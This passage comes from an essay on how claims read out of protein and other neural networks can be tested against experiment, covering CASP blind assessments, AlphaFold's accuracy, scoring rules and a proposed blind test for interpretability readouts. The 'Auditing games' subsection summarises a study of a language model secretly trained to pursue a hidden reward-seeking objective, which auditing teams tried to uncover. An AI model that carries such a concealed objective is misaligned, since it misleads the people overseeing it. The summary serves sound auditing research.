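| ESM-1b, regression on 20 proteins | 41.1% | 66.1% |

The fourth row is a useful control because one protein is far too little data for a regression to learn how proteins fold. Most of the information about contacts must already have been in the attention tables.

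The Categorical Jacobian, a method from 2024, reads contacts from a model without using its attention. It replaces each amino acid in turn with each of the 19 others and records how the model's predictions change at every other position, which takes about 5,700 runs for a protein of 300 amino acids. The result has the same form as the couplings of a Potts model, and researchers reduce it to contacts in the same way. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compared this method with averaging ten attention heads, chosen using ten proteins.

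Thorstenson also came closer to testing the contacts against later experiments. Of 553 structures deposited after ESM-2's training data were collected, only 56 had no close relative in a large sequence database. On 29 of these, the average of ten heads had a precision of 46% among the top *L*/2 pairs, and the Jacobian 37%. The Jacobian had reached 73% on an older benchmark. Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, because the newer proteins may also be harder to predict. Contacts were also defined between different atoms in the two sets, so the 73% and 37% are not strictly comparable.

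### Right contacts, uncertain mechanism

Many researchers took these results to mean that protein language models had learned which positions evolve together, as a Potts model does. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by renaming the amino acids in all the sequences of a family. Every alanine might become a tryptophan, for instance, and every tryptophan a lysine. Renaming doesn't change which columns of the alignment vary together, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences gives the same contacts. Batra and Keluskar fixed in advance both the procedure and the result that would refute their expectation.

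When Batra and Keluskar swapped amino acids only within chemically similar groups, ESM-2 still predicted about 66% of its original top contacts, compared with an average of only 1.5% without that restriction. The model's predictions evidently depend on which amino acids are present, and they conclude that accurate contacts don't prove that a model infers them from coevolution.

That conclusion is sound, but a network that had memorised every family's couplings perfectly would also fail this test. ESM-2 reads one sequence at a time, so any information it has about a family's coevolution must be stored in its weights, in terms of the ordinary amino acids. With those renamed, such a network would no longer recognise the family. MSA Transformer is a fairer case because it reads a whole alignment, and the renamed alignment still contains all the evidence a Potts model needs. MSA Transformer kept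 15%, although it had never trained on renamed proteins either.

The dispute over how the network calculates contacts doesn't affect whether those contacts are correct, because a predicted contact is a claim about the protein. On the ordinary sequence of ubiquitin, a small protein found in nearly all complex cells, ESM-2's contacts were more than twice as precise as the Potts model's.

Researchers have started to look for finer structural detail in sparse autoencoder features. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) studied the smallest version of ESM-2 and found that between 84% and 94% of features, depending on the layer, were significantly associated with the local shape of the chain. Many of these associations may be weak, because the researchers tested only whether they were better than chance. The shapes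 also came from AlphaFold's predictions, so the associations have yet to be confirmed with measured structures.

### AlphaFold against density maps

The structures AlphaFold predicts are its ordinary output, not something read out of the network, but they show how detailed a comparison with experiment can be. After AlphaFold's success in the CASP blind assessment of 2020, some scientists suggested that where a prediction disagreed with a published structure, the published structure might be wrong.

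Most published structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and build a model of the atoms to fit the map. The map is therefore closer to the raw data than the published model is. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared both AlphaFold's predictions and the published models with 102 such maps.

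They recalculated the maps without using the published models. Calculating a map requires a rough starting model, and they used AlphaFold's predictions for this, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold. The predictions still had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Gently bending the predictions towards the published models raised their correlation to 0.67, so part of the error was a gradual distortion or a misplaced section of the protein.

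A protein's shape also varies a little with its surroundings. To allow for this, Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of published structures in which the same protein had packed into different crystals. The table gives the errors in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

| AlphaFold's confidence (0–100) | Median error | Share wrong by more than 2 Å |
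|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

About 7% of the side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another, were clearly incompatible with the maps, compared with 2% between pairs of crystals. The share was also 7% among the 733 amino acids that the original publications specifically discussed. Such errors matter little when comparing distantly related proteins, but they could mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a protein's pocket.

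The 10% in the top row needs careful interpretation because AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, estimates whether each amino acid is placed correctly relative to its neighbours. If one half of a protein swings on a hinge, every amino acid in that half can be several ångströms out of place even though its local surroundings are right. But some of the errors were local. In one protein, AlphaFold's prediction for a stretch of six amino acids fitted the map poorly despite confidence above 90, while the published model fitted it closely.

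These proteins were probably easier to predict than most. AlphaFold predicted 86% of their amino acids with very high confidence, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues also used only the best maps. They had started each map from a prediction, so choosing the best maps may have excluded some of the worst predictions.

Independent checks are becoming harder to find. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases in which crystallographers used AlphaFold's predictions to solve new structures, including some for which no known structure was a good enough starting point. These cases are a success for AlphaFold, but a structure solved with the help of a prediction is a slightly less independent test of that prediction.

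### Confidence as a forecast

A confidence score is an estimate of a predicted structure's error, made before the experiment, so the experiment can test the score as well as the structure. In the test shown in the table above, the scores ranked the errors correctly. Using a score as a probability is harder. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions given an 80% chance of being right turn out to be right.

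*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) tested AlphaFold's confidence scores for complexes of two or more proteins. One of these scores, ipTM, rates from 0 to 1 how well AlphaFold has placed the proteins against each other. People often read ipTM as the chance that the complex is right, but this overestimated the number of successes, especially at stricter standards. "Right" can mean acceptable, medium or high quality, and one number can't be the probability of all three.

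They correct the scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the success rate observed at that score and averages neighbouring rates wherever a higher score did worse. For example, if 4 of 10 predictions succeeded at a score of 0.7 and only 3 of 10 at 0.8, both scores would become 35%. The corrected probabilities closely matched the success rates on new antibody complexes and on other complexes held out from the fitting.

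The probabilities transferred less well to other collections of complexes. When Sagadinov and colleagues applied a correction fitted on general complexes to 304 complexes from another collection, it did worse than the raw score at the two lower standards and better only at the highest. Refitting it on about 30 complexes from the new collection improved the calibration at all three. All 304 pairs were already known to bind, so the probabilities don't apply to pairs of proteins that may not bind.

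A confidence score that is reliable for one question can also be useless for another. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3's predictions of how a mutation deforms a protein were no better where pLDDT was high. Flaws in training can distort confidence scores too. *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models* (2026) fixed a mismatch between how antibody models run in training and in use, and the confidence scores of most of the models became more accurate.

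### Why structures were easier to test

Because evolution produced thousands of protein families, many with thousands of sequences each, biologists could apply the same procedure repeatedly and learn when it fails. That is how Ovchinnikov and colleagues knew how many sequences they needed before trusting a model. By contrast, the claim that fragments of DNA in the blood differ in Alzheimer's disease is a single claim tested on 25 people, and nobody yet knows how often claims of that kind prove correct.

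The claims were also exact and didn't depend on anyone's wording. A fixed formula turns couplings or attention into a ranked list of residue pairs, and the residues in each pair either are or aren't within a stated distance of each other. Each sparse autoencoder feature, by contrast, needs a written label, and the person writing it can make it vague enough to be hard to refute.

Structural biologists solve protein structures for their own reasons and deposit them in a public archive, so new measurements arrived whether or not anyone wanted to test a prediction. The rule that Nanog binding depends on spacings of 10.5 bases is as exact as a predicted structure, but a laboratory is unlikely to move those two motifs apart except to test the rule. Hospitals photograph retinas every day, so testing the five surviving differences between men's and women's eyes would require only a shared archive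 and someone to take the measurements.

Analysts could test some feature labels using the existing archive of protein structures. These structures often show bound metal ions, so an analyst could fix a rule for predicting which positions bind zinc, publish its predictions for proteins without a known structure, and score them as new structures appear.

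## How does CASP run a blind test, and could readouts be tested the same way?

An analyst who publishes her own zinc-binding predictions still decides which proteins to include, what counts as a match and when to stop waiting for new structures. Researchers who predict protein structures leave these decisions to other people in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994. CASP is a blind assessment, which means that teams submit their predictions before the true structures are public and others score them.

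### How a round works

The seventeenth round, CASP17, took place in 2026. CASP (2026) gives the timetable, and CASP's call for targets gives the rules for laboratories.

1. Laboratories offer structures that they expect to make public soon. Until the modelling ends, they keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the public archive.
2. The organisers publish each protein's amino acid sequence, between late April and the end of July.
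3. Automatic prediction servers reply within days. Teams that use human judgement get longer, and the season closes at the end of August.
4. Each team can submit up to five models of a structure and names one as its first choice.
5. The laboratories send the measured structures to the organisers by 1 September.
6. Independent assessors compare the models with the measurements. They can't compete in the part they assess, and teams may not contact them directly.
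7. The organisers publish the models and scores, and the teams describe their methods. A team that sends no description gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.

The organisers hold the file containing a team's prediction, so nobody has to trust the team's account of when it made the prediction, and the team can't quietly drop a bad one. The team has also already named its first choice among its five models, so it can't point to the best one afterwards.

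Old CASP rounds can't be reused as blind tests because their answers are now public. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues that general-purpose language models' recent success at predicting structures comes from memory. Even a new structure may resemble one that a program trained on, so a blind test doesn't remove every form of leakage.

### GDT_TS

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". University of Virginia Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* describes it as the percentage of α-carbons that lie within a threshold distance of their measured positions. (An α-carbon is the central carbon atom of an amino acid.) The full score averages four thresholds:

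GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the largest percentage of α-carbons that a program can bring within 1 ångström of the measured positions by moving and turning the whole model, and the others use 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a model places 120 of them within 1 Å, 160 within 2 Å, 180 within 4 Å and 190 within 8 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 95, so the model scores 81.25 out of 100.

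A few large errors lower the score only slightly. If a model of a 200-amino-acid protein is perfect except for a loose tail of ten amino acids placed 30 Å from their correct positions, it scores 95. The root-mean-square error, a more familiar measure, would be √(10 × 30² / 200), or 6.7 Å, which would make an excellent model look poor.

If a model of a hinged protein gets both halves right but the angle between them wrong, its GDT_TS is not much above 50, because the program can line up only one half at a time. Assessors therefore split some proteins into separate evaluation units and score each alone. GDT_TS also ignores side chains and doesn't distinguish an error of 0.9 Å from one of 0.1 Å.

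### Thirty years of results

In the early rounds, the assessors mainly asked whether the methods were useful at all. According to CASP, teams first correctly computed the folds of most proteins in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaFold won that round. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, produced many structures about as accurate as experimental ones, and the median of the best GDT_TS scores passed 90. DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but other teams built on its program and greatly improved the predictions for complexes of several proteins.

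Progress then slowed. CASP's website lists more than 120,000 models of over 150 targets in the 2024 round, CASP16. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports over 128,000 submissions from 110 groups but only 101 experimental targets. The target counts may differ because the organisers released some targets in more than one stage.

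For single proteins, the best scores hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include CASP's organisers, think most models are now as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. In *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found no protein whose fold every team had missed. Large proteins remained harder to predict. Of the 21 evaluation units on which no team reached a score of 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

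Predictions in other categories were less accurate. Deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting RNA structure, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known. Antibodies bound to their targets were also difficult to predict, probably because the two have not evolved together and so show few of the paired sequence changes that reveal which parts are in contact.

The results for small molecules bound to proteins show why an assessment needs controls. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it comfortably beat every team that entered. Without it, the winning team would have looked like the state of the art.

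The results also depended on the error threshold. Modellers usually count a molecule as correctly placed if the error is below 2.5 Å, but a chemist choosing the next compound to make would probably want it below 1 Å. Only about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met the stricter threshold. Teams did worse at ranking the molecules by how tightly they bind. Their rankings reached a Kendall's τ of 0.42, meaning that, ignoring ties, they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving teams the measured structures did not improve their rankings.

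Many of the published charts show the best score that any group achieved on each target. These scores show what is possible, but they are picked from many attempts after the answer is known. Nobody could have had that accuracy in advance without knowing which group to believe. Yuan and colleagues call choosing between models a persistent weakness of most groups.

### CASP17

The organisers aimed CASP17 at problems that deep learning had not solved, such as antibodies, RNA and proteins with several shapes. During the season, CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups and 25,945 submissions. The organisers planned to release the assessment the day before the conference opened in Rome on 30 November.

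On that date, Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their models. The information came from the supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team, and includes rankings but no scores. A team can come first without improving on the 2024 plateau, so the rankings don't show whether anyone solved the antibody problem.

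CASP17's results will also be hard to compare with those of earlier rounds, because as a rule of thumb the organisers wanted targets that AlphaFold 3 predicts poorly. Suppose two programs each predict about 80% of proteins correctly and their errors are unrelated. On a set of only the proteins that the first program gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second still scores about 80%, although they are equally good. CASP's rule is much looser, but it would tend to favour programs that differ from AlphaFold 3.

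### Who pays for an independent test?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded CASP for many years. The grant record, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for 2024 and an end date of 31 May 2025. The NIH did not renew the grant, and CASP nearly shut down before Google DeepMind provided interim funding that summer.

DeepMind was therefore helping to pay for a test that had made its own program famous and that still uses the program as a yardstick. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, is also on CASP17's scientific advisory board, where the website lists him under DeepMind. (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that he has since announced his departure.)

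A funder would find it hard to influence the scores. Outside laboratories measure the structures, the named assessors for CASP17 all work at universities or public research institutes, and anyone can rescore the published models. Influence over which problems to include would be harder to detect, although choosing proteins that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong doesn't seem to favour DeepMind. The greater risk is probably that CASP depends on a company whose priorities can change. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in 2026 that the team no longer exists, so DeepMind now has less at stake in the results and perhaps less reason to keep paying.

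### Other ways to get an answer key

CASP relies on laboratories to hold back structures for a few months. Three related projects get their answers differently.

Each weekend the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, publishes the sequences of those it will release a few days later. CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) sends these sequences to prediction servers, collects their models before the release and scores them automatically. This produces new results every week with little effort, but leaves no time for human judgement, and many of the proteins closely resemble known ones.

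CASP inspired other efforts, including CAFA, the Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation, according to Bigler, a science writer for the NIH institute that funded CASP. Teams predict the functions of thousands of proteins, and the organisers then wait for biologists to discover some of them. *A large-scale evaluation of computational protein function prediction* (Radivojac and colleagues, 2013) describes the first round, in which teams received about 48,000 proteins. Over the following months, 866 of these gained a function backed by experiment. For comparison, the organisers also entered two simple methods, one that copied functions from similar proteins and one that gave every protein the same list of common functions.

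Waiting takes almost no effort, but biologists choose which proteins to study, so the 866 were not a random sample. A prediction can also count as wrong just because nobody has tested it yet.

In CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments), teams name compounds that they expect to bind a chosen protein, and CACHE buys and tests them. *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024) describes a search for molecules that bind part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Twenty-three teams chose 1,955 compounds, and 73 (3.7%) appeared to bind. The teams then proposed close relatives of those 73, and after further tests CACHE confirmed seven chemically distinct families by two methods. Most of the early hits therefore did not lead to a confirmed family, which is a good reason to test a surprising result in a second way.

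| | Source of the answers | Typical wait | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Structures that laboratories hold back | Months | Depends on donated structures |
| CAMEO | Weekly releases from the archive | Days | Many easy cases, servers only |
| CAFA | Functions that biologists discover later | Months or longer | Missing answers look like wrong predictions |
| CACHE | Compounds bought and tested for the purpose | A year or more | Cost, and one protein at a time |

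### Auditing games

Interpretability researchers already run one kind of blind test, called an auditing game, in which one group secretly trains a language model to have an unusual trait and other teams try to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring programs used in its training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams who knew nothing about this had three days to investigate.

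The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, well-chosen prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but with only one team in the restricted group, nobody can separate the effect of access from the team's skill. The successful teams also had several tools, so their success does not show that they needed the autoencoders.

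The answer key is reliable because the organisers put the trait in the model themselves. This also means the game tests only claims about the model, so a team that correctly reports an obsession with reward has learned nothing about medicine or chemistry.

Organisers could run a similar blind test by building a law into simulated data, training a network on the data and asking teams who haven't been told the law to read it out of the network. Cranmer and colleagues did much the same with simulated springs, although they already knew the law. Such a test would be an easy way to screen out methods that don't work, but a method that works on simulated data may fail on real data.

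### A proposal for readouts

As of December 2026, no blind assessment appears to exist for claims about nature that are read out of neural networks. The design below is a proposal that nobody has tried.

**One kind of measurement.** The first round should cover a single subject, because nobody can sensibly rank a claim about retinas against one about chess. Heat stability in proteins would suit it well. If a laboratory alters every position in a set of proteins, one at a time, the organisers can use the same data to score any rule about which positions matter. Experiments on this scale are feasible. In 2023 Kotaro Tsuboyama and colleagues published about 776,000 measurements of folding stability, covering every single change of amino acid in 479 small protein domains. (They measured folding energy, so our analyst would have to restate her prediction in those units.)

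The organisers would look for laboratories that have already planned such measurements and are willing to delay publishing the results by a few months. Drug companies might also help, since two of them gave CASP16 a total of 228 complexes of proteins with small molecules. For claims about DNA, the organisers could learn from CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, which has long used unpublished data to test predictions about genetic variants.

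All teams would use the same form to submit a claim. They would state the claim in words and provide a script that applies it to new cases without calling the network. They would also identify the model and the feature, list the data and literature they used, and give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the result. Each team could enter up to ten claims, and every claim entered would count. Before anyone saw the data, the assessors would reject any claim that no possible result could contradict.

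**Comparators under the same rules.** An established program for estimating the effects of mutations would forecast the result of every claim. Two other comparators would enter claims of their own:

| Comparator | If its claims do as well as the readouts |
|---|---|
| Experts or AI agents with the same data and literature but no access to the network | Looking inside the network was not needed |
| The same reading procedure applied to a network with random weights | Training the network was not needed |

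**A score for numbers.** For a 90% range from *l* to *u*, statisticians use the interval score:

score = (*u* − *l*) + 20 × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

A lower score is better. Raising the upper end of the range by one degree adds one point to the score but removes 20 if the result lies beyond it, so it lowers the expected score only when the chance of that is above one in twenty. Teams therefore do best by giving a range that the result has a 5% chance of falling above and a 5% chance of falling below.

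If this score were used alone, teams could do well by making trivial claims. For example, a team could predict that randomly chosen positions differ by between −1 and 1 °C, and it would get an excellent score of 2. The organisers should therefore rank teams by their gain, which is the established program's score on the same claim minus the team's score.

| Claim | Team's range | Program's range | Result | Gain |
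|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked positions resist heat | 2 to 6 °C | 0 to 2 °C | 3.1 °C | 24 − 4 = 20 |
| Marked positions resist heat | 2 to 6 °C | 0 to 2 °C | 1.3 °C | 2 − 18 = −16 |
| Random positions make no difference | −1 to 1 °C | −1 to 1 °C | 0.2 °C | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The gain quantifies Popper's idea of a risky prediction. A team gets a large gain only if the result agrees with its claim and would have been surprising without that claim.

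The **independent assessors** would be protein scientists who do not enter that round. They would score the claims without knowing which came from readouts and which from comparators, then publish every claim with its result.

### Obstacles

Even within one subject, there may be too few claims to judge each team's skill. In CASP, every team answers the same question about the same protein, whereas each team reading a network finds something different. Measuring every position partly solves this by putting all the rules on one scale, but a team with ten claims still has far fewer chances to show its skill than a CASP team with a hundred proteins. If many teams entered, some worthless claims would pass by chance, so a team should have to succeed again in a second round before anyone treats its method as proven.

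Answers are also slow and expensive to get in many fields. At the 2024 rate, CASP's grant would have been about $1.3 million over a two-year round, and it did not have to cover the experiments. Paying for measurements would add to the cost. For a protein design contest in autumn 2026, Anthropic and the testing company Adaptyv offered over $1 million to make and test more than 5,000 proteins, or roughly $200 each. If measuring melting temperatures cost about the same, the analyst's test on 100 proteins, with one unaltered and two altered copies of each, would cost about $60,000. That is affordable for one claim but not for hundreds, unless they share the same data. A claim that a blood signal predicts dementia ten years ahead would take ten years to test, although old frozen samples could shorten the wait if nobody had already analysed them.

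The gain discourages safe claims, but it doesn't ensure that anyone enters. A company that hopes to sell a blood test has little reason to risk a public failure. The organisers could let outsiders enter readouts that others have published, provided these are described precisely enough to turn into a script. The fragment-length variables for Alzheimer's disease would qualify if their weights were public.

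A new assessment will probably make mistakes. CASP had been running for 30 years when CASP16 added three new challenges to the usual ones, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that they had learned little from these challenges because few groups took part and the experiments had design flaws. A first round for readouts should be a small pilot whose scores carry little weight.

The hardest problem is showing that the hypothesis came from the readout. A team may get its idea from a paper or a biologist's hunch and only later find a feature that fits. The claim may then be true and the gain large even though the feature contributed nothing. Asking the team to list its sources helps only if the team knows where its idea came from.

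AI agents make a fairer comparison possible. The organisers could start many copies of the same agent with the same instructions, data and budget, and randomly give half of them access to the network's internal activity. The others would see only its outputs. If 30% of claims made with access to internal activity held up, and 15% of those made without it did, about 120 independent claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both groups would need the same reference databases, because the effect of unequal access to them could easily be mistaken for the value of looking inside the network. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without it.

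## What does a passed or a failed test show?

Suppose the analyst's revised rule about heat-stabilising positions fails on 100 new proteins, with an average difference of 1.3 °C instead of the 2 to 6 °C she predicted. Her rule may be wrong, but the dye may also have given inaccurate readings, or she may have been wrong to assume that a stabilising position should help a protein resist heat in a test tube.

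### Where the fault lies after a failure

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

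The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to illustrate that a failed test can be due to either the theory or another assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was at fault. Both proposals were reasonable, and astronomers could check each one by looking for the planet.

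The analyst can treat her own excuses the same way.

| What may be wrong | Example | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | The feature appears in only one training run of the autoencoder | Retrain the autoencoder and look for the feature again |
| Label | The feature responds to something other than buried positions | Use the label to predict where the feature is active in fresh proteins |
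| Model | The network learned a quirk of its training sequences | Repeat the readout on a network trained on other sequences |
| Translation into a measurement | The positions help the protein fold in a cell but do not resist heat | Measure a different consequence of the same claim |
| Assay | The dye does not track unfolding | Include mutations with known effects, or use a second instrument |
| Sample | Too few proteins, or unusual ones | Measure more, chosen at random |

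The first three rows explain how she might have arrived at a false rule. They aren't reasons to keep the rule after a failed test, because a colleague can apply it without the network. If the translation, the assay and the sample are sound, the rule is false however good the readout was. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), on the single-cell networks Geneformer and scGPT, describes a control experiment that checks explanations in the upper half of the table. It used several tissues and was designed to show whether the fault lay in the autoencoders' training data or in the networks themselves.

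When a test fails, how likely each part is to be at fault depends on how doubtful it was beforehand. Suppose the analyst gave her rule a 30% chance of being right, the translation 80% and the assay 95%, and suppose any one fault would make the test fail. The chance of failure was then 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 77%, and the failure raises the probability that the rule is false from 70% to 0.70/0.77, or 91%. If she had started out 90% sure of the rule, the same failure would leave only a 32% chance that it is false, and the translation would be the most likely fault. Astronomers had good reason to keep Newton's theory when a prediction failed, but an analyst seldom has good reason to keep a new label from a sparse autoencoder.

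### What else could explain a pass

A successful prediction depends on other assumptions as well as the hypothesis, and *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* argues that success supports each of these individually only under certain conditions. One problem is that two errors can cancel each other out. If the true difference were 1 °C and a faulty instrument tripled every reading, the analyst would measure 3 °C and her prediction would pass. Measuring her known mutations would expose this error, but other explanations for a pass need other checks.

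| Why a prediction may pass | What this puts in doubt | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The test data share a confounder with the training data | The claim | Hold the suspected confounder fixed, or intervene |
| Chance | The claim | Repeat the test on new cases |
| Somebody knew the answer already | The credit given to the readout | Search the literature up to the date of the readout |
| The answer was easy to guess | The credit given to the readout | Put rival guesses through the same test |

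If none of these explains the pass, the claim is probably true, at least for the kind of cases tested. A claim that was already known or easy to guess may also be true, but it gives researchers no reason to look inside a network next time.

Confounders can be hard to recognise in a readout that makes biological sense. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* examined a network trained on gene activity in blood. The genes the network gave the most attention tended to score lowest on other measures of importance (with a correlation as strong as −0.57). Several of them also rose and fell with markers of many unrelated types of blood cell. The attention may therefore have reflected a technical factor, such as the amount of RNA in each sample. If RNA yield also differed between patients and healthy people in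 a second cohort, a claim about those genes would pass there because of the same confounder.

### Did looking inside help?

To earn credit for a readout, researchers have to show that its claims do better than claims that take less work to get. The obvious comparisons are with claims from random features, an untrained network, a simple model fitted to the raw data, an expert in the field, and a language model asked directly for hypotheses.

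Partly random autoencoders have scored about as well as fully trained ones on three tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 for the match between features and their written descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 at identifying a concept from a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at editing what a model treats as fact. In a simulation with 3,200 known features, three of four popular autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features.

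The comparison made it easier for the autoencoders with random directions to do well, because the rest of each one was still trained. The least restrictive version also let every direction turn up to 37 degrees from its start, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a test that does distinguish trained autoencoders from those with frozen random directions, based on how a model handles one grammatical task.

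Learned features can also clearly outperform random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared 131,072 learned features with the same number of random ones on a matching task. The researchers wrote down beforehand that the learned features had to do significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and they concluded that the learned features were responsible for the result. The two sets were not perfectly comparable, because 11% of the random features never became active on the sample used to calibrate them.

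Untrained networks raise the same worry as the random copies of BERT described earlier. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, descriptions fitted the features of both about equally well. Unlike the features from trained networks, though, those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words and did not become more abstract in later layers. They also cite work on chess in which trained networks gave much better features than random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a measure that does distinguish the two. In trained networks, each feature after a processing step depends on fewer of the features before it.

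All these scores rate features. Comparing claims about nature would take a shared test on new data, like the blind assessment proposed earlier.

A simple model of the raw data is often the hardest baseline to beat. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether attention in Geneformer predicts which genes will change when experimenters turn down another gene. Across 280 such experiments in one line of cells, attention had an AUROC of 0.70, the same as plain correlation between genes. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell, without considering which gene had been turned down, gave 0.88. Adding attention to a model built from simple gene statistics changed its score by −0.0004. Kendiukhov also planted an artificial signal in simulated data and the analysis found it, which shows that the analysis could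 have produced a positive result.

How the hypothesis was translated into a measurement still matters here, because turning a gene down may hardly change the activity of another gene that it really regulates. The cell can compensate, and changes are easier to detect in genes whose activity varies a lot. Attention recovered some regulatory links listed in databases, although about three-quarters of that signal disappeared once Kendiukhov accounted for the genes' overall activity. The failed test therefore counts heavily against using attention to predict the effects of turning genes down, but less against the idea that attention contains any regulatory information.

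Comparisons with experts and language models appear to be rarer. An expert should guess before seeing the readout, and should make only as many guesses as there are claims from the network. This limit matters even more for a language model, which can produce hundreds of guesses. The answer may also have been in its training data. If it suggests the same blood signal as the readout, this shows that the researchers didn't need the readout to get that hypothesis, but not whether the language model could have produced an unpublished one. HypotheSAEs is a good model for testing the competing guesses, since it tested rival methods on the same held-out texts with the same pass rule.

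### Rediscovering what people already know

In a controlled rediscovery, researchers hide known facts from a method and test whether it finds them. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) did this with images in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder, without labels, on the activity of an image network, then used labelled photographs to test how well single features picked out each kind of object. The average precision was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the best of three older methods. On 4,600 fish photographs, an improved autoencoder had a feature with a precision of at least 0.3 for 7 of 10 body parts, but it did worse on rare parts.

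They also tried pairs of butterfly subspecies that have evolved to look alike. They ranked features by how well each separated the two members of a pair, and an expert on the team examined the top five. In all three pairs, the highest-ranked feature matched a trait biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart, as did 60% to 100% of the top five. For one feature, the picture with the strongest response in one species was a mislabelled butterfly of the other. This was a small discovery, since the error was not among the known answers used to check the features.

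Rediscovery is a useful first check, because a method that can't find fish heads is unlikely to find subtler traits. But the task is easier when the answers are already known. In the object and fish tests, the researchers used the labels to choose the best of 16,384 features for each concept, which isn't possible when the trait is unknown. The butterfly test is closer to real use because the ranking needed only the subspecies names, but the expert still knew which traits would count as success.

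Known facts also tend to be conspicuous, and the poor results for rare fish parts suggest that a method that finds conspicuous facts may miss less obvious ones. Rediscovering known facts doesn't show how often a method produces false leads, because a feature that matches no known trait could be a new trait or an accident of lighting. Researchers can also adjust a method until it finds the known facts, which they can't do with facts nobody knows yet. Beattie and colleagues present their work as validating an instrument and leave new discoveries to future research.

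### How many people does a test need?

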